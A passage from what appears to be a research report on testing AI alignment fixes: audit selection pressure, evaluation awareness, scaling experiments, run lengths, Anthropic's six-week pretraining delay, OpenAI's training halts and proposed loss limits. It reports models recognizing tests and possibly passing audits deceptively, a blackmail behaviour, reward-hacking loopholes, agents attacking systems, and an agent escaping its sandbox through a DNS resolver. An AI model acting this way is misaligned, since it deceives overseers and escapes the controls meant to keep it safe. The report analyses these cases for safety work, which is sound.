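If each audit independently misses 30% of misaligned models, then m is 0.3ⁿ for n audits, or 9% for two. The 30% is a made-up figure for illustration.

| Attempts that produce an aligned model | 2 audits | 3 audits | 6 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 3% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 45% | 20% | 0.7% |

In the case with two audits where only 10% of attempts succeed, a developer that tried once and gave up after a failed audit would release a misaligned model about 8% of the time, because it would usually release nothing. If it retried until a model passed, it would release a misaligned one 45% of the time. Retrying is much safer with six independent audits.

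Real retries aren't independent, as discussed earlier. A careless fix can also raise m by teaching the model to behave well only in scenarios like those in the audits.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist made a similar objection to the Claude 4 system card. nostalgebraist argued that if a developer tests many checkpoints and releases one that passes, the released model is certain to have passed, so the result is little evidence of alignment. The model could have passed these particular tests by chance, while closely related models often fail similar ones, or it could be deceptive and recognize tests. nostalgebraist doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive but found little in the card to rule it out.

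Several people who worked on the assessment replied. One said they had relied mostly on adaptive methods, which keep searching for new inputs that make the model misbehave, and had not iterated very hard against the results. To address the blackmail behavior, for example, they had decided not to train on similar scenarios because that would have been too narrow a fix. The same person conceded that adaptive testing can have the same problem, because a developer could still iterate until its best searches found nothing.

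Another argument was that testing early checkpoints had provided useful evidence, because if Opus 4 were hiding bad intentions, it would very likely have revealed them at some point in its development, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This is a good argument when a model learns to misbehave before it learns to hide it, but it is weaker if the model can already recognize tests when RL begins.

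In a risk report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) explained that test results mainly affected broad decisions, such as how much safety training to do. Staff also experimented with a few dozen RL prompts created with their auditing tool, but saw no appreciable change in the model, even in the narrow areas that the prompts targeted. They kept adding new tests throughout training. So selection pressure from the tests was probably weak in this case.

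The assumption that audits are independent looks less secure for newer models, because a model that recognizes tests could pass several kinds of audit for the same reason. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to estimate how often this recognition affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

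After the July 2026 incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside its limits.

Keeping some tests out of the cycle of retraining and retesting would help. nostalgebraist suggested using such tests rarely, ideally only once, after all other work is finished. A co-author replied that Anthropic had not held any tests back completely for Opus 4, but had given less weight to those that had informed training. Held-back tests matter most where retries are easiest. A developer that can run only four full-scale tests in two years can't put much selection pressure on its audits, but one that branches every few days can easily make a hundred attempts.

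### Extrapolating from smaller models

A developer can also train a series of smaller models from scratch, each size once with the fix and once without, and use the trend to predict the effect at full size. Unlike a late branch, these runs test the effect of having the fix in place from the start of training.

The series can take very little compute. If the developer trains two models at each of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, all six together take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. At 40% of peak speed, each of the two largest models takes about three days on 1,024 H100s, and the developer can train all six in parallel.

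The same small-model results can support different predictions for a frontier run. Suppose the fix lowers the rate of misbehavior by 20 percentage points in the smallest model, 16 in the middle one and 12 in the largest of the three, with a tenfold increase in computation at each step. The benefit may shrink by 4 points with each increase, in which case it would be 12 − 3 × 4 = 0 after three more, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Alternatively, each increase may leave 80% of the benefit. That predicts 12.8 points for the largest of the three, close to the 12 observed, but about 6.6 points at 10²⁶ FLOP.

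The developer couldn't tell these readings apart with ordinary tests. If misbehavior at the largest size falls from 30% to 18% and each model goes through 1,000 scenarios, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, more than twice the 0.8-point gap between 12 and 12.8. The developer would know that the fix works on small models but not whether it does anything at the frontier.

Some faults don't follow a smooth trend, because they depend on abilities that small models lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

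Anthropic looks for ways to cheat in new environments before it uses them, but it missed the ones in Mythos 5.1's computer-use environments. This was partly because it had checked them with older, less capable models, which couldn't find some of the tricks that Mythos 5.1 later used. It had also failed to recheck old environments after improving its process. The company has since found that weaker models can discover more of these tricks if they get much more computation to think with, along with suitable prompts and software. A small model that is given enough computation may therefore be a better stand-in for a frontier model than its size suggests, at least for finding loopholes.

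Little public evidence shows how alignment fixes scale with model size. The studies of filtering, added documents and better example responses described earlier relied mainly on small or mid-sized models. Anthropic's sandbox tests are mildly encouraging, since Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 all had low escape rates though they differ in size. But nobody outside the company can measure the new training's effect at each size without a version of each model that lacked it.

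The Mythos 5.1 card contains one comparison with and without a safeguard across three model sizes. The safeguard is a set of probes against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. The probes inspect that material before the model acts on it. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the results for models using written reasoning, from smallest to largest. The reductions are this report's own calculations.

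| Model | Successful attacks without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 19% |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 80% |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 61% |

The probes' effect had the same direction across models, but its size varied and didn't rise or fall steadily. A developer that had tested them only on Sonnet 5 might have dropped them as nearly useless, while one that had tested them only on Opus 5 would have expected too much on Fable 5.

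This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the three models also differ in their training, and other safety measures sometimes sent requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of the one under test. The probes also work outside the model's weights, so a fix that changes the training data might scale more predictably. Still, the results are a reason to test a fix on at least one model close to the frontier before relying on a trend from small ones.

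### Whether longer runs help overseers

The student whose 2023 study tested the optimal-length model also pointed out that long training runs give researchers more calendar time to examine a model while it trains, for instance by studying its internal activity or by setting up "honeypots", fake opportunities to misbehave. On this view, shortening a run has a drawback for alignment even if it allows more tests.

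A shorter run leaves less time to react. Suppose a developer uses four times as many chips and finishes a 100-day run in 25 days. If staff take three days to notice and diagnose a fault, the model goes through 12% of its training in that time instead of 3%. Returning to the checkpoint from before the fault still loses only three days of calendar time, but the fault has affected the model over four times as much training.

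The student also noted the main reply to this argument, which is that researchers can pause even a short run. A three-month run with a two-week pause takes about three and a half months. With two months of overhead per run, four such runs fit into 24 months, the same number as without the pause. Only two nine-month runs fit into that time. The chips can do other work during the pause. Anthropic did something similar when it paused its riskier RL environments, as described earlier. It kept some of them paused after most RL had resumed, until staff could review them by hand or improve the monitor.

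Pausing a run is usually better than slowing it down, because the developer can stop when there is something to inspect. In a nine-month run, the developer spreads the same attention over long periods when nothing unusual may be happening, and still has only one finished model to learn from at the end.

Long runs have a stronger advantage when overseers can't order a pause. The student thought run length mattered even more for governments than for researchers, because periodic inspections of data centers could miss a short run entirely. If inspectors visit every 90 days and a run starts at a random time, the chance that a visit falls during the run is its length divided by 90 days. That is 100% for a 90-day run, 33% for a 30-day run and 8% for a one-week run. More frequent visits, or a duty to report large runs in advance, would offset much of the disadvantage of short runs.

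Slower training could also be worthwhile, even though it means fewer runs, if the training itself is dangerous. During RL, a capable model may act on real software for weeks, and a developer can pause only if it notices a problem. If the developer's monitors take days to detect a serious fault and the model could do lasting damage in that time, slower training limits how much more capable the model becomes before anyone stops it. Otherwise, a developer willing to pause benefits more from several short runs than from one long one.

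## Delaying a run to improve alignment first

A developer can also pause before a run begins, while they can still change anything about it. Pausing at this point also leaves no half-trained model idle.

### What the start of pretraining settles

Once pretraining begins, a developer usually has to start again to change things such as the number of weights, their arrangement in layers, or the way text is split into tokens. The developer can still remove documents that the model has not yet trained on. Changes to midtraining, SFT and RL can wait until those stages begin.

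A fix that has to be in place from the first day therefore has a deadline, and missing it by a few weeks can be expensive. Suppose a developer trains its models back to back, and a new data filter will be ready six weeks after the next run is due to start. The developer can start on time and use the filter in a later run, or hold the run for six weeks. If it holds the run, it has a model trained with the filter

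- 10.4 months after the original start date instead of 18, if training takes nine months,
- 4.4 months after it instead of 6, if training takes three, and
- 2.4 months after it instead of 3, if training takes one.

Delaying a run helps most when runs are long. If training takes one month, a delay brings the result less than three weeks sooner, by our calculation, and the developer goes without a model it could have had in the meantime.

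The example also assumes that the developer knows when the filter will be ready. Alignment research seldom finishes on schedule, and a developer may delay a run for an idea that turns out not to work.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely, although he considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He also disclosed, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that Anthropic had delayed its own next run. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, which it had decided were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. Amodei wrote that no incident had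 prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed.

The start of pretraining is a natural deadline for security too, because from the first checkpoint onwards there is something to steal.

A six-week delay is useful only if people spend it working on alignment. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to other projects, including alignment. A hundred people do about eleven and a half person-years of work in six weeks, though the transfers may well last longer than the delay.

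A delay of this length leaves time for some kinds of test. By the earlier estimates, training a pair of small models at 10²³ FLOP, one with a fix and one without, takes about three days. If staff then spend a week studying the results, they can do four rounds in six weeks. A pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take 29 days, so it would also fit, but a long RL run after it would not. So a developer can use the delay to choose better fixes, but the delayed run is still the first full-scale test of those fixes.

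Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had given anything up, or had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone would probably blow the whistle. RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff transfers as a separate cost.

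Outsiders can't settle this without knowing the original schedule and how Anthropic used its chips in November and December. Amodei's statement covers only the pretraining of the next model, so Anthropic can still continue pretraining existing models or run more RL on them. The doubt matters a great deal to anyone treating the delay as evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. It matters less for testing, because if the January run includes alignment fixes that would have missed a November start, Anthropic will learn sooner how well they work, whatever it had originally planned.

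### OpenAI's halt in September

OpenAI stopped training in September 2026 for a different reason. On September 20, an agent it was testing on an information-search task got around its lack of internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, explains that the agent used a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped all inference for its most capable models, which also stopped RL because the models couldn't produce rollouts.

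OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Counting from the incident, the halt lasted 11 days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed RL and internal use of its most advanced models, and barred internet access during frontier training.

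| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Pretraining of the next model, before it began | RL and internal use of the most capable models |
| Length | At least six weeks | 11 days |
| Reason | A higher standard of alignment and security | An agent's unauthorized internet access |
| What the developer could change | The whole training recipe, and security | Sandboxes, network access and other controls around the model |

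OpenAI could try its fixes quickly because they didn't require new training. It had already paused for two weeks in late July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and had announced stronger controls on August 18. About a month later, the September escape showed that these controls were not enough. OpenAI had a second set in place by October 1, about ten weeks after the first pause began. A developer could not try two pretraining fixes in that time if each took three months.

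OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company's halt came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

### What six weeks cost

The optimal-length model gives a rough estimate of how much is lost by delaying pretraining. The calculations here are this report's own and use the 2025 growth rates, under which the longest run worth doing is 8.6 months.

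If the finish date stays fixed, a delay of d months shortens a run of L months but lets it start with better chips and methods. From the earlier formula, x × e^(1 − x), the run keeps this share of its effective compute:

(1 − d/L) × e^(d/8.6)

For a six-week delay, d is about 1.38 months, and the second factor is 1.17 because better chips and methods add 17%. An 8.6-month run loses 16% of its time, so it keeps 0.84 × 1.17 ≈ 98.6%. A three-month run loses 46% of its time, so it keeps only 0.54 × 1.17 ≈ 63%.

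A developer that already owns its chips gains from better methods but not better hardware, which reduces the 17% to 13% (last column of the table).

| Planned run | Change in effective compute | Change if the chips stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4% gain | No real change |
| 8.6 months | 1.4% loss | 5% loss |
| 6 months | 10% loss | 13% loss |
| 3 months | 37% loss | 39% loss |
| 2 months | 64% loss | 65% loss |

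An 8.6-month run loses almost nothing because it is already at the best length. Current runs are probably much shorter, so the lower rows are closer to what Anthropic would face if it kept its finish date. Anthropic could make up the 39% loss by using about 63% more chips for the remaining seven weeks, if it could take them from other work.

A developer with a three-month run is more likely to postpone the finish date. It then trains for the full three months and gains the 13% to 17%, but releases the model six weeks later. Amodei likewise described the downside in terms of Anthropic's position in the race. How far Anthropic falls behind depends on how much its rivals are delayed too. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 total about 25 days, so if they delayed its models by the same amount, Anthropic would lose only about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI.

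If each test takes three months of training and two of overhead, four tests take 20 months, so a developer with a 24-month window can delay one run by six weeks and still complete all four. Delaying every run by six weeks would reduce the number to three, unless the developer used the delays for diagnosis and design already counted in the two months of overhead.

The delay also does little to slow AI progress in general, because research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If he is roughly right, Anthropic's delay creates almost no extra time for later tests, so its main value lies in what goes into the January run.

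### Limits on pretraining loss

A shared rule could create longer gaps without leaving one company behind. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. His example, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

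According to The Rupture Brief, models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate of decline that Cotra and Denain measured, loss falls from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, or roughly one cycle of training and evaluation.

Under such a limit, a developer could train several models to the same loss and change only the alignment fixes. Each would be a full-scale test on an equally good base model, which is rare when every new model is meant to be better than the last. Pachocki also expects alignment audits to work less well in the next range of loss, partly because models will recognize tests more often. Stopping before that range would let developers do more of their testing while the results are still informative.

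The limit doesn't necessarily increase the number of tests. Suppose it lasts 12 months and each test takes five, so there is time for two. Without the limit, there would also be time for two, while chips and methods improved by a factor of about 4. If researchers keep finding better methods and save them, the first run after the limit ends can use them all. The developer then reaches the same capability at about the same time, having done two tests either way. Tests under the limit are easier to compare with each other, but the fixes that pass them have to work after a fourfold jump that comes immediately afterwards.

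Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this accumulation of unused methods a significant problem, because a company that broke the agreement could catch up quickly and the methods could leak or be stolen. They still think the delay is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would be much more in favor of a version that also restricted the accumulation.

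The catch-up may be incomplete. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that AI progress drives further progress, so catching up after a pause in the growth of training runs is less realistic than it might seem. If the limit halved the rate at which chips and methods improved (on a logarithmic scale), the fourfold increase would take 18 months instead of 12, and a developer would have time for three tests instead of two.

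#### More RL instead

According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan objected that developers under such a limit would put more effort into RL, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path". RL can raise capability without lowering loss, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

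Whether a limit helps test RL fixes depends on how far this substitution goes. Suppose a certain increase in capability normally takes 12 months. If each test of an RL fix takes two months of RL and two of overhead, three tests fit into that time. Ivanov estimated that, for open models, capabilities improve about half as fast when the base models are equally good. At that speed, the same increase would take 24 months, which is enough time for six tests.

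Suppose developers respond by moving computation into RL, and progress recovers to three quarters of its normal speed. The increase then takes 16 months, enough time for four tests. If their RL runs also grow from two months to four, there is time for only two tests, fewer than with no limit. These scenarios are illustrations calculated for this report, not forecasts. They suggest that Kaplan's objection is serious for testing as well as for safety during training, and that a limit would be much more useful if it also covered RL progress.

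#### Measuring the limit

A limit leads to extra tests only at the companies it stops. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, two models could predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 each. If one splits the document into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so only the second has fallen below a limit of 0.70.

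Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but developers also test on different text. Kaplan noted that each company uses its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and they worry more about deliberate gaming. A model trained never to output the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

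#### Other ways to make time

Amodei's essay proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A waiting period gives staff time to examine a finished model before the company uses it to speed up research, but it does not lengthen training.

Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If each test takes five months, these delays leave time for at most one more test. He recommends a longer period.

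Lifland also prefers limits on the computation that companies use for AI research. By Greenblatt's formula from earlier, halving that computation with the same staff would slow software progress to about 73% of its former speed, so a given improvement would take about 37% longer. A limit would avoid much of the accumulation problem because researchers would discover fewer methods. But it would have to exempt full-scale tests of alignment fixes. Otherwise, the developer would have more time for those tests but fewer chips to run them on.

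The number of tests also depends on how a limit ends. Larsen and colleagues mention that developers might lift one gradually. If better chips and methods made four times as much effective compute available by the end of a 12-month limit, a developer could increase its effective compute in four steps of about 42% each and run a five-month test at each step. This would take 20 months and allow four tests during the increase, whereas an immediate return to the old trend would allow none.
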